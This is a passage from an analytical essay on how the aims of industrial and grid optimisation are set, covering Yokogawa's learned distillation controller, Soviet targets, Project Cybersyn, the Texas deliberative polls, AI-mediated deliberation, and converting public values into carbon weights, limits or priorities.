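Yokogawa (2022) lists the controller's aims as keeping the liquid at a suitable level, keeping all products within specification and using as much waste heat as possible. The announcement does not include the reward formula. Such a formula might subtract points for each departure from the target level, each kilogram of off-specification product and each tonne of steam used. If it weighted steam too heavily, the controller could learn to let the level stray from its target. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the learning algorithm with Yokogawa, says reward design is the key to reinforcement learning.

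The controller learned in a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that it needed only about 30 learning trials. Engineers then compared its choices with live data and past operating data, including data from periods when problems occurred. For six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. When it took over the valves, rule-based limits restricted its actions, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed on, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

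The trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that no one had to take over and that the column made no off-specification product. The companies had set 30 days as the minimum for success. The trial ended because the plant was due for maintenance.

Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had adopted the controller for regular use after almost a year of testing, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C. The announcement reports a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control, but a footnote limits this to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's use. It also lists improved safety as a benefit, citing lighter workloads and fewer chances for human error, but gives no count of incidents or injuries.

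Yokogawa may not have kept the same AI model in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use and presents this as a strength. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later account on the company's website, describes a new version of the model that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. If Yokogawa had changed the model by then, the year of stable operation is weaker evidence that one trained model can keep working after a plant is modified.

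An ENEOS Materials manager told a Yokogawa user conference that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. This is a long record for a learned controller on real equipment, but the people reporting it have an interest in the controller's success. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and a Yokogawa vice president wrote the article in Chemical Processing. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the trial, and managers from both companies had sat on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines on judging the reliability of AI in plant safety. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but an outside audit would make them more convincing.

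The operators had some influence over the result. One test before the trial was whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the team now wants to keep it within 2%. The announcements include these judgements about how well the controller does its job, but they don't mention any discussion with people outside the two companies about what that job should be.

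### What has followed

Yokogawa (2025) reported a larger installation at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers jointly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The first results were a 10% to 15% cut in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and a cut of about 5% in electricity use. Evaluation was still under way. An Aramco vice president named efficiency, sustainability and shareholder value as the aims of the company's AI programme.

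Other companies have kept people in charge of applying a model's suggestions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium that draw on more than a million simulations run in advance. The models suggest settings within seconds, and operators review them before changing anything. In a published study, Evonik's researchers found that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024. This figure isn't directly comparable to Yokkaichi's 40% because the baselines differ, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Evonik is also working on sending results to the control system automatically.

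The most ambitious plans have the least evidence to support them. According to WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), the petrochemical company Borouge and the automation company Honeywell completed a proof of concept in Abu Dhabi for what they hope will become an AI-driven control room. The results "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency and 15% lower operating costs. These figures are projections from a test, and the companies have not decided how far to extend it.

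*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explains why chemical plants have been slow to adopt machine-learned control. Plants must always meet quality and safety limits, they rarely yield enough experimental data for training, and detailed simulators are often too slow to supply the missing data. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to improve a plant's existing operating recipe. A recipe is a sequence of steps, such as raising the temperature steadily until some condition holds. An engineer can read it before using it, which is much harder with a neural network that moves valves directly.

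Assembly plants have gone further in removing people from the floor. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has for years used robots to build other robots, with no staff present for long periods. Xiaomi says its Beijing phone factory, which opened in 2024, can run around the clock with hardly anyone on the lines. Robots can repeat programmed movements while managers set the schedule from an office, so an empty floor doesn't show that AI chooses the targets. With fewer workers, fewer people can be injured or rushed, but pollution and short-lived products still affect people outside the factory.

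Factories have so far used language models mostly for planning. Emerson (2026), an automation company, announced agents that let engineers question process simulations in ordinary language and help planners draw up refinery plans and decide which crude oil to buy. A user directs the work, and conventional software does the calculations, as with the agents for grid studies. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart have connected language-model agents to a small modular production line in a laboratory, where the agents plan a task and also call the machines' functions. A laboratory line is very different from a factory where a wrong command could injure someone. But even an agent that only plans can affect a factory's aims. If a planner asks for the best schedule without saying what "best" means, the agent or the software it uses has to choose a definition.

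### Who has a say

Owners and the managers they appoint choose a factory's objective, while regulators mostly set its constraints. In the European Union, a large chemical plant needs a permit that limits its emissions, and neighbours can comment on the application before the authority decides. Safety law limits workers' exposure to dangerous machines and substances. A 2024 EU ecodesign regulation also lets the European Commission set minimum durability for whole groups of products. Factory formulas usually omit durability. The public therefore has some influence over how much a plant may emit, but normally none over how the software chooses among the settings the permit allows.

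Employees have more say in Germany than in most countries. Employees of a private workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

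This can cover a process controller. If the system at Yokkaichi were in Germany and recorded which operator switched it off and when, the employer would probably need the council's agreement to use it. The council might have no veto if the system recorded only data on valves and liquid levels that no one could connect to a person. Since a 2021 reform, employers must also tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and the law treats an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess an AI system. The veto still depends on monitoring. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT through private accounts, largely because the employer could not see what they did there.

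A council can also bargain over working hours, bonus rates and some health measures, so it can influence the pace that the scheduling software takes as given. It can't make the employer give more weight to reducing solvent vapour. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. But the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties. Workers' interests also differ from the public's. A works council might welcome a controller that makes shifts easier even if it raises emissions, and people who live near the plant have no seat on the council or the board.

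### Soviet output targets

Even under public ownership, someone has to turn the public goal into a target for each plant. Soviet planners mainly used targets for gross output, measured in tonnes, metres or roubles, and managers' bonuses depended on meeting them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories made the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan counted chandeliers by weight. Steel mills with targets in tonnes had a similar reason to roll their sheets too thick, which wasted metal and left customers with heavier products. The economist Alec Nove collected many such cases from the Soviet press in his books on the Soviet economy. The best-known example, a nail factory that met its tonnage target with one gigantic nail, comes instead from a cartoon in the satirical magazine Krokodil.

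Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with émigrés and on Soviet publications, shows that the distortion went beyond the products. Managers understated what their plants could do to get easier targets, hoarded materials, and rushed production at the end of the month. They also avoided beating a target by too much, because planners would raise the next one. Soviet newspapers reported many of the same practices, so the evidence does not depend only on émigrés, who might have had reasons to describe the system harshly.

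Better computers alone would not have solved this. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out that people can distort planning data for their own ends no matter how fast a machine processes it. Sensors make some figures harder to fake, but the chandelier factory had no need to fake its figures, because its chandeliers really were heavy.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried a different approach under Salvador Allende, the socialist president elected in 1970. His government had nationalised many companies and in 1971 asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run them. The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, included a network of telex machines linking factories to Santiago, software that checked the factories' figures, an economic simulator and an operations room with screens on the walls. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational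 Planning* describes it as a feedback system in which people made the decisions, rather than an attempt to optimise the whole economy from the centre.

Engineers first drew a flowchart of each factory to find its bottlenecks, and chose a few indicators to report every day, such as raw materials, output and the number of absent workers. For each indicator, Beer wanted to compare what the factory did, what it could do with its present means and what it could do if obstacles were removed. Suppose a mill made 80 tonnes in a day, could have made 100, and could make 125 with a better supply of yarn. Its productivity would be 80/100, or 0.8. Its "latency", Beer's term for how much of its potential it could already use, would be 100/125, also 0.8, and its overall performance would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. These ratios would let officials compare a mill with a cement works even though they make different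 products.

The software then had to separate real changes from noise. It used a Bayesian filter, a statistical method that revises the probability of each possible explanation as new figures arrive. If 5% of workers are usually absent and one day 9% are, the cause could be chance, a one-day problem, a lasting move to a higher level or the start of a rising trend. One day's figure isn't enough to distinguish these with much confidence. If the next two days also show 9%, a lasting change becomes much more likely, and the software alerts the factory.

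In Beer's design, an alert went first to the factory, which had a set time to deal with the problem. If the indicator did not recover in that time, the alert passed up from the firm to its branch of industry, then to the sector and finally to the economy as a whole. The delay was meant to protect the factory's independence. Its length was a political choice as well as a technical one, because a shorter delay would give ministers more control.

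Much of this never came into regular use. The historian Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes a project that was still being built when the military overthrew the government in September 1973. Medina found that by that May, Cybersyn included about 27% of the nationalised companies to some degree. These companies earned half of the sector's revenue, but far fewer had working models. The telex network was the simplest part of the system and the most useful. When truck owners and other businesses went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were short and direct the roughly 200 trucks they still had. Because the network was used for fast communication between people, this gives little evidence about how well the filter or the alarms would have worked.

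Medina also found that workers played a much smaller part than Beer had intended. Beer wanted them to help model their own factories, since they knew the machines best, but engineers did the modelling and dealt mainly with managers and technical staff. Workers' knowledge could improve the indicators, but workers gained little power to decide what the indicators should measure. A count of absent workers, for instance, helps someone who wants to keep production going. Workers might have chosen to start with accidents or the speed of the line.

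Beer had a separate plan, called Cyberfolk, for hearing from the public. People at home or in community centres would use a meter with a dial that turned between unhappy and happy while a politician spoke on television. The system would add up the settings and show the total to the politician and the viewers at once. The project got no further than prototypes. The meters could have shown a minister within seconds that an announcement was unpopular, but everyone who disliked it would have turned the dial the same way, whether they wanted a factory to produce more, pollute less or slow down.

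## How the public can be asked what infrastructure should aim for

To learn more than Cyberfolk's dials could have shown, someone has to present people with the alternatives, explain what each would cost and decide whose answers to count. Utilities, regulators and governments mostly do this in one of four ways.

| Route | Who takes part | What they learn first | What it produces | Whether it binds anyone |
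|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's hearing | Anyone who attends or writes in, and groups that formally join the case | The case documents, which are often technical and partly confidential | Comments and evidence for the case record | The regulator must consider the record but can reject what commenters want |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people, selected by lot to resemble the population | Talks by experts over several days or weekends | Joint recommendations | Only as far as a government keeps its promises |
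| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of 150 to a few hundred people | Balanced briefing papers and panels of opposing experts | Each person's answers before and after | Usually no one, though a law can require a utility to consult |
| Online or AI-assisted deliberation | From groups of three to tens of thousands of people | Anything from a full briefing to nothing | Survey answers, a summary of opinions or a shared statement | Rarely anyone |

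### Hearings and who gets heard

In most US states, a utilities commission approves electricity prices, and often power plants and lines too, through a procedure that resembles a court case. Minnesota's five commissioners must base each decision on criteria in the law and on the evidence in the official record. According to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Public Utilities Commission's Public Participation Processes* (2020), the public's main role is to add to that record. A farmer who explains that a new power line would cross her irrigation system gives the commissioners evidence they can use. If she says that the state should care more about outages than about price, they may have no legal criterion for considering it. Hearings therefore suit questions about a particular project better than questions about what a utility is for.

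People who only want to state a view can send a comment, which the Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Guide to public participation in PUC proceedings* compares to a letter to an elected official. Berkeley Lab (2026) advises commenters to rely on facts, explain how their community would be affected and propose solutions. But in Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting the Public in Public Utilities Commissions*, advocates in California complain that comments rarely seem to change a decision.

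A person or group can get more influence by intervening, which means joining the case as a formal party. But Payne and Eisen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Energy Democracy*, point out that utilities know the subject far better than intervenors do and keep some of the data confidential. They propose using AI to help citizens analyse the filings, though AI can't analyse data the utility withholds. In Minnesota, the auditor found that the commission's website did not explain how to intervene. For its meetings on Line 3, a disputed oil pipeline, the commission mostly used its usual room, rationed seats with tickets and changed the rules from one meeting to the next. Staff barred several people, including representatives of formal parties. The commissioners replied that they were rebuilding the website and had added staff for public outreach.

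Paying intervenors helps with some of these problems. AI Now Institute's *Regulate Public-Utility Commissions to Ensure Meaningful Public Participation* reports that 20 states have authorised such payments and that California has awarded more than $3 million to 14 intervenors. Federal rule-making has similar problems. The Center for Progressive Reform (2023), an advocacy group, analysed more than 52,000 comments on five climate and energy rules and concluded that the process reaches too few people, especially in communities that already bear the most pollution and disadvantage.

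Opening the hearings to more people is one remedy, but it may not be the best. Jacobs (2024) argues that wider participation in energy agencies can conflict with other things the law expects of them, such as expertise, effectiveness and decisions that aren't arbitrary. This is a strong argument for leaving decisions in particular cases to a trained commission, but a weaker one against asking the public anything. Jacobs proposes deliberative bodies of stakeholders that work outside individual cases. Such bodies could discuss general aims before a commission has to apply them. Utilities in Texas had already tried something similar with ordinary customers.

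### How the Texas polls worked

In the mid-1990s, Texas required its electric utilities to consult customers when they drew up integrated resource plans, which set out how a utility will meet future demand. The companies first tried focus groups, but these were small and poorly informed. They also held open meetings. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane write in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (1999) that most of the people who came represented interests with a lot at stake. These attendees knew the subject well but were nothing like the general public.

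Eight utilities then turned to deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin had devised a few years earlier. The first took place in Corpus Christi in the summer of 1996 and the last in Dallas in October 1998. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003), a report for the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives the fullest account. Lehr helped to organise the polls, and Fishkin co-wrote the other main study, so the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the method.

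Each poll began with an advisory committee drawn from the utility and from groups that disagreed about energy, including environmentalists, consumer advocates, the oil industry and large industrial users. The committee approved the questionnaire, briefing papers, expert panels and programme. Its members had to agree that the material treated every side fairly, but they did not have to agree about energy policy.

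Interviewers then telephoned a random sample of customers, asked them the questions and invited them to a meeting of one to three days. About 175 to 250 people came to each meeting. The utility paid them $150 to $200 and lodged them in hotels. They discussed the options in groups of 12 to 20, each with a trained moderator, and agreed on questions for the experts. Regulators and utility managers came to listen and sometimes to answer questions. At the end, each participant filled in the same questionnaire again, in private and without having to agree with the others.

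A couple of hundred participants are enough to detect a large change across all customers, but much less useful for studying small groups. For a random sample of *n* people who are evenly split on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√*n*. The meetings averaged 208 participants, which gives a margin of 6.8 percentage points and matches the 6 to 7 points that Lehr and colleagues report. The telephone surveys were larger and had a margin of 3 points. If 20 of the participants at a meeting depended on medical equipment at home, the margin for their answers would be about 22 points, so an organiser who wanted to know what such people think would have to invite more of them.

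The formula also assumes that the people who come are like those who stay away. On average, only 7.7% of the people whom interviewers tried to reach ended up at a meeting. Luskin and colleagues compared those who came with those who only gave a telephone interview, and found significant differences on 6% of the policy questions, about what chance would produce. The participants did know more about electricity and were less satisfied with their utility. The comparison is reassuring about people who declined the invitation, but it excludes the majority, who never gave an interview.

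### What the customers concluded

Before the meetings, more than half of the customers in most of the polls wanted their utility to pursue renewable energy first. Only 5% to 25% put energy efficiency first. Afterwards, more customers put efficiency first in every poll, and support for renewables had often fallen. The change was greatest in Corpus Christi, where the share putting renewables first fell from 67% to 16% and the share putting efficiency first rose to 46%.

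The customers still supported renewables after the meetings. The median amount they would add to their monthly bill for renewable energy ranged from $1 to $5 across the utilities before the meetings, and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. The median for efficiency was zero in all but one poll before the meetings, and between $1 and $3 afterwards. Averaged over the eight polls, the share willing to pay something extra for wind or solar power rose from 52% to 84%. From watching the discussions, Lehr and colleagues concluded that participants had come to see efficiency as the better bargain for now and renewables as an investment. People had also learned that wind and sun could not yet supply all the power needed. Because renewables fell in the ranking while willingness to pay for them rose, either measure alone would have been misleading.

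People usually pay less than they say they will. Lehr and colleagues therefore treat the dollar figures as a measure of how much customers cared about one option compared with another, not as a forecast of spending. Turning such answers into numbers an optimiser can use takes further steps.

Lehr and colleagues also report that people's values stayed fairly stable while their choices among energy sources changed. This would be useful if it held generally, because an objective based on stable values would need less frequent revision. The evidence is mixed. Customers rated having enough electricity very highly both before and after deliberating. But answers changed significantly on half of the 18 questions that Luskin and colleagues class as values, compared with 42% of the 146 policy questions. In the first three polls, the importance of using the cheapest fuel fell from about 8.7 to 7.4 out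 of 10, while the importance of meeting everyone's basic needs even at a higher price rose from about 6.6 to 7.4.

The participants' answers mean little unless they understood the subject well enough. The share of factual questions they answered correctly rose by an average of 22 percentage points. In Corpus Christi, the share of participants who knew which energy source produced most of their electricity rose from 20% to 68%, but the share who knew how much of their bill paid for fuel fell from 22% to 14%. Knowing the fuel share matters less for deciding whether to pay $2 more a month for cleaner air than for calculating a fuel budget, provided the experts have worked out the $2 correctly.

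A persuasive speaker or a slanted briefing might also have produced the changes in opinion. According to Galbraith and Price's *How the Public Got Behind Texas Wind Power*, one advocate at the Corpus Christi meeting flew a kite in a nearby field during the lunch break to hint at how windy the place was. The polls had no control group, but opinions moved in similar ways across the eight meetings, although 141 of the 231 experts appeared only once and none appeared at all eight. No single speaker can explain that pattern, but a bias common to every event could, since the same small circle of organisers ran the series.

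An advisory committee can make sure that the answer options are balanced, but it is harder for it to notice a missing question. Customers rated avoiding outages as important, though less so than having enough electricity. Yet Lehr and colleagues, who observed more than 100 small-group discussions, did not see the groups discuss outages. The researchers suspect that people expected a reliable supply to stay reliable. The El Paso questionnaire did not ask about outages. The polls therefore reveal little about what Texans would have paid to avoid a blackout like the one in 2021, or who they thought should lose power first.

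### From the polls to the wind farms

The polls did not oblige anyone to build anything, but the utilities knew that the state's Public Utility Commission was watching. Its chairman, Pat Wood, was on the panel in Corpus Christi. When a customer asked for a law to encourage renewable energy, Wood answered that the market would meet any demand. The customer slammed his hand on the podium and the audience growled. Wood then said "we'll have to do something about it". He later said that the change in support for conservation and renewables had opened his eyes.

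The utilities began to include renewable energy in their resource plans, with all customers sharing the cost. Central Power and Light, which had held the first poll, proposed adding 25 to 50 cents to each monthly bill for a wind farm. When opponents challenged the plan, the company asked the poll's participants about it, more than a year after their meeting. They found the charge acceptable and thought the company might do even more. This is direct evidence against the objection that opinions formed in a weekend soon fade. But it covers only one group and one small charge, and doesn't show that customers who hadn't attended a meeting agreed.

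A 1999 Texas law opened the retail electricity market to competition and required for-profit retailers to get about 3% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2009. Analysts expected this requirement to add 2,000 MW of new capacity. By 2003, developers had built more than 1,000 MW, including 915.7 MW of wind power in 2001.

The polls probably did more to make the 1999 requirement politically easy than to determine how many turbines developers eventually built. Wood's change of mind and the utilities' revised plans support this view. Luskin and colleagues call the large investments in West Texas wind a direct result of the polls, but Lehr and colleagues write that crediting the polls alone would be "disingenuous". Texas has excellent wind, turbines were improving, a federal tax credit helped to pay for new wind farms, and bids for them were already competitive with fossil-fuel plants.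 Governor George W. Bush had told Wood to "get smart on wind" before the polls changed Wood's mind. The growth that later made Texas the leading wind state also depended on billions of dollars' worth of new power lines.

Restructuring also ended the planning requirement that had led the utilities to hold the polls. Utilities later used the method in Nebraska in 2003 and Nova Scotia in 2004, and Vermonters took part in a poll in 2007. The results did not always favour more ambitious goals. In Vermont, support for producing most or all of the state's electricity within its borders fell from 78% to 69%, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices*.

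### Citizens' assemblies

Members of an assembly have to agree on recommendations, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer separately. Requiring agreement produces something a government can act on, but it also gives confident speakers more chance to shape the result. The EDRC (2026), a British research centre on energy demand, counts about 30 climate assemblies in the United Kingdom and 220 across Europe.

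France held the best-known national citizens' assembly on climate. President Emmanuel Macron called it after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. He asked 150 people, chosen by lot, how, in a spirit of social justice, to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, questioned experts and, with help from lawyers, wrote 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass these on "without a filter" to a referendum, parliament or ministers.

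He rejected three straight away, including a 4% levy on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, but the climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. They also wanted to make thorough home renovation compulsory by 2040, but the law mainly restricts letting the least efficient homes. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

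If a parliament had to accept every proposal, its decisions would be made by 150 unelected people whom voters could not remove. Changing the proposals was therefore not undemocratic in itself, but it looked like a betrayal after the promise of no filter. A government could avoid this by saying at the start which decisions are open and by publicly explaining each rejection. Most of the French proposals were bans, duties and subsidies, which gave little indication of how much one aim should count against another. The members also chose not to propose a carbon tax, which would have given emissions a price that an optimiser could use directly.

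Finland asked a citizens' assembly which ways of steering households' energy use are acceptable, a question closer to how the grid works. According to the University of Turku's *Citizens’ Assembly on Energy*, the organisers invited 8,000 randomly selected people, almost 200 volunteered, and about 70 took part. Quotas made the group resemble the population in age, gender, education, housing type and place of residence. But only about one in 40 of those invited volunteered, and quotas can't correct for any unusual interest in the subject among them. The assembly's task was to support work already under way in the ministries, so it had no power to decide.

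Taking part in an assembly may also benefit its members. *Deliberative mini publics as learning schools for democracy* studied Poland's first national assembly, which dealt with energy poverty, and found that members came away more interested in politics and more confident that they understood it. This doesn't mean that their recommendations were better than a ministry's.

### Deliberation online

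Hotels, travel and moderators make both polls and assemblies expensive. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform built at Stanford University to run deliberations without any of the three. It puts people into video groups, ideally of 8 to 15, manages a queue of speakers, keeps the group to its agenda and privately encourages quiet members to speak. It can also suggest arguments that the group has hardly discussed. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, and 54 events had at least 100 participants.

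The best evidence on whether the platform works as well as a meeting comes from a trial in Finland, which Gelauff and colleagues cite. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person or by ordinary video call, both with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where participants had only sound, had mostly similar results. Both studies were still under review. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, say they have not managed to reproduce the mutual understanding that grows over meals and coffee, and that people can drop out as easily as they join, with one click. Someone without a quiet room or a good connection may not be able to join.

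Lower costs could matter a great deal for infrastructure. Few utilities would pay to fly 200 people to a hotel to discuss one narrow question, such as how electric cars should share the limited capacity of a local cable. If deliberation cost less, a utility could hold a two-hour session on that question and repeat it when circumstances change.

### AI as mediator

Other systems use AI to work on the content of the discussion. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top-ranked statements. Members then rank these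 themselves and criticise the winner, and the program writes new versions for a final vote. A round takes about 15 minutes.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but the human mediators were fellow participants, not trained facilitators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views extra weight.

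People can agree on a statement without agreeing on a trade-off. Everyone in the storm-hit town might approve of "protecting vulnerable residents while limiting losses to business", but the repair software would still have no value to assign to an hour without power. A mediator that aims for approval may favour vague wording because it is easier to approve. For infrastructure, organisers would do better to have the group compare specific options, such as a longer outage for the warehouses against a shorter one for the nursing home.

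A later experiment came closer to this by having groups divide real money. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three. In each round, a group had five minutes to discuss by text how to split a budget among three charities, and then each member made a final allocation. These allocations determined how the researchers distributed $7,200. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, an AI facilitated some rounds but not others.

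The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed where the money went, by up to 5.5 percentage points for some charities. Participants preferred having it, mainly because they felt more included, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The discussions lasted only five minutes, and longer ones might weaken or strengthen the effect. A shift of that size in a utility's €100 million repair budget would move €5.5 million, and the people affected might report that the process was especially fair. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor check on such a facilitator. An organiser could instead run some groups without it and compare the allocations.

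Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, favour using AI to summarise large consultations because it can sort thousands of contributions that no team of facilitators could read. But they cite research showing that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order of the input. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into a general heading such as "community impact". In a consultation about power cuts, the same could happen to comments from the few people who rely on electric breathing equipment. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified their comments and letting them object. He also argues that public bodies lack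 the staff to check such tools and have no agreed standard to check them against.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that people's attention also limits how many can take part, because however fast the mediator is, they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This could include people who would never give up a weekend to take part, but the representative would have to predict how its person's views would change on hearing the arguments. One that relied on the Corpus Christi customers' initial answers would have argued for putting renewables first, which only 16% of them still wanted by the end of the meeting.

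## Turning public judgements into weights, limits and priorities

Participants in a poll or assembly answer in words, rankings or dollars on a monthly bill, and someone has to convert those answers into a form an optimiser can use. A value can become a weight, a constraint or a strict priority. A strict priority comes ahead of other aims, however much it sets them back. Even when everyone agrees about the value, the choice among these forms can change which power plants run.

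### Carbon as a weight, a limit or a priority

Take the two plants from the dispatch example again. Demand is 100 MW, each plant can produce up to 80 MW, and a megawatt-hour costs $30 from plant A and $50 from plant B. Now suppose that A emits 1.0 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and B emits 0.4 tonnes. With a carbon weight of *w* dollars per tonne, the problem becomes:

Choose outputs *a* and *b* to minimise (30 + *w*)·*a* + (50 + 0.4·*w*)·*b*

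Plant A scores better until 30 + *w* equals 50 + 0.4·*w*, which happens when *w* is about $33.33.

| Rule | Plant A | Plant B | CO₂ per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon weight below $33.33 | 80 MW | 20 MW | 88 tonnes | $3,400 |
| Carbon weight above $33.33 | 20 MW | 80 MW | 52 tonnes | $4,600 |
| Limit of 70 tonnes an hour | 50 MW | 50 MW | 70 tonnes | $4,000 |
| Lowest carbon first, then lowest cost | 20 MW | 80 MW | 52 tonnes | $4,600 |

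Raising the public's carbon weight from zero to $33 would not change dispatch, but raising it to $34 would make the plants swap places. A real grid has hundreds of plants, so the steps are smaller, but dispatch still changes in jumps. Before a panel debates whether the weight should be $20 or $30, an engineer should check whether the choice would change any plant's output.

No weight reliably produces the compromise in the third row. At exactly $33.33, every mix of the two plants gets the same score, so the software could return any of them. At any other weight, the software returns one of the extremes. People who want the compromise on this grid have to ask for it as a limit.

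The limit still implies a price. To cut one more tonne, the grid has to move 1.67 MWh from A to B at $20 per MWh, so the limit's shadow price is again $33.33. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), likewise explains that the shadow price of a pollution limit shows how much more an economy could produce if it polluted slightly more. An operator could publish this price so that people who chose a limit without thinking about money can see what they are paying for the last tonne cut.

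Limits can cause trouble when conditions change. If demand rose to 150 MW, the two plants could meet it, but even their cleanest mix would emit 102 tonnes. Under a rigid limit of 70 tonnes, the optimiser would run B at 80 MW and A at 38 MW, and cut off the remaining 32 MW of demand. Few people who voted for cleaner air would have wanted power cuts. If demand fell to 60 MW, plant A could supply all of it and emit only 60 tonnes, so the limit would have no effect.

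Engineers often soften a limit by charging a penalty for breaking it. With a penalty of $200 for each tonne above 70, this grid would stay within the limit at a demand of 100 MW but exceed it at 150 MW, because the $6,400 penalty is far less than the cost of shedding load, valued at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The penalty turns the limit into a weight that applies only above 70 tonnes. A panel that chooses a limit therefore also needs to say what should happen when the grid can't meet it.

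A strict priority allows no such exceptions. Suppose the grid also had a plant C that emitted 0.39 tonnes and cost $500 per megawatt-hour. A rule that puts carbon first would run C before B, spending an extra $450 to save a hundredth of a tonne. This works out at $45,000 a tonne, which is probably more than people mean to spend when they say that the climate comes first. Strict priorities work better for aims that a plan can meet completely, such as keeping a dialysis clinic connected, because the optimiser can then turn to the other aims.

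### When people name different numbers

Suppose three citizens study the question and choose carbon weights of $10, $40 and $45. Their mean, $31.67, leaves the cheap dispatch in place, while their median, $40, swaps the plants. The choice of average therefore determines whether the grid emits 88 or 52 tonnes an hour.

The mean reflects how far apart people's figures are, but this also gives people a reason to exaggerate. The citizen who wants $45 could say $100 and lift the mean to $50, whereas the median would stay at $40. The median also can't lose a majority vote to any other number if people are choosing a single number and each prefers results closer to their own figure, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. This doesn't hold when people choose several weights at once, because a majority may prefer another combination to the set of medians.

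Voting on whole plans can create a different problem. Suppose one plan is cheap, another is clean, and a third includes extra backup capacity.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cheap | Clean | Firm |
| Ben | Clean | Firm | Cheap |
| Cleo | Firm | Cheap | Clean |

Ana and Cleo prefer the cheap plan to the clean one, Ana and Ben prefer the clean plan to the firm one, and Ben and Cleo prefer the firm plan to the cheap one. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the chair holds a vote between two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing which plan to leave until last.

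In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever voting rule removes this kind of difficulty altogether. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people over three or more options into one collective ranking. It imposes four conditions:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
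- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.

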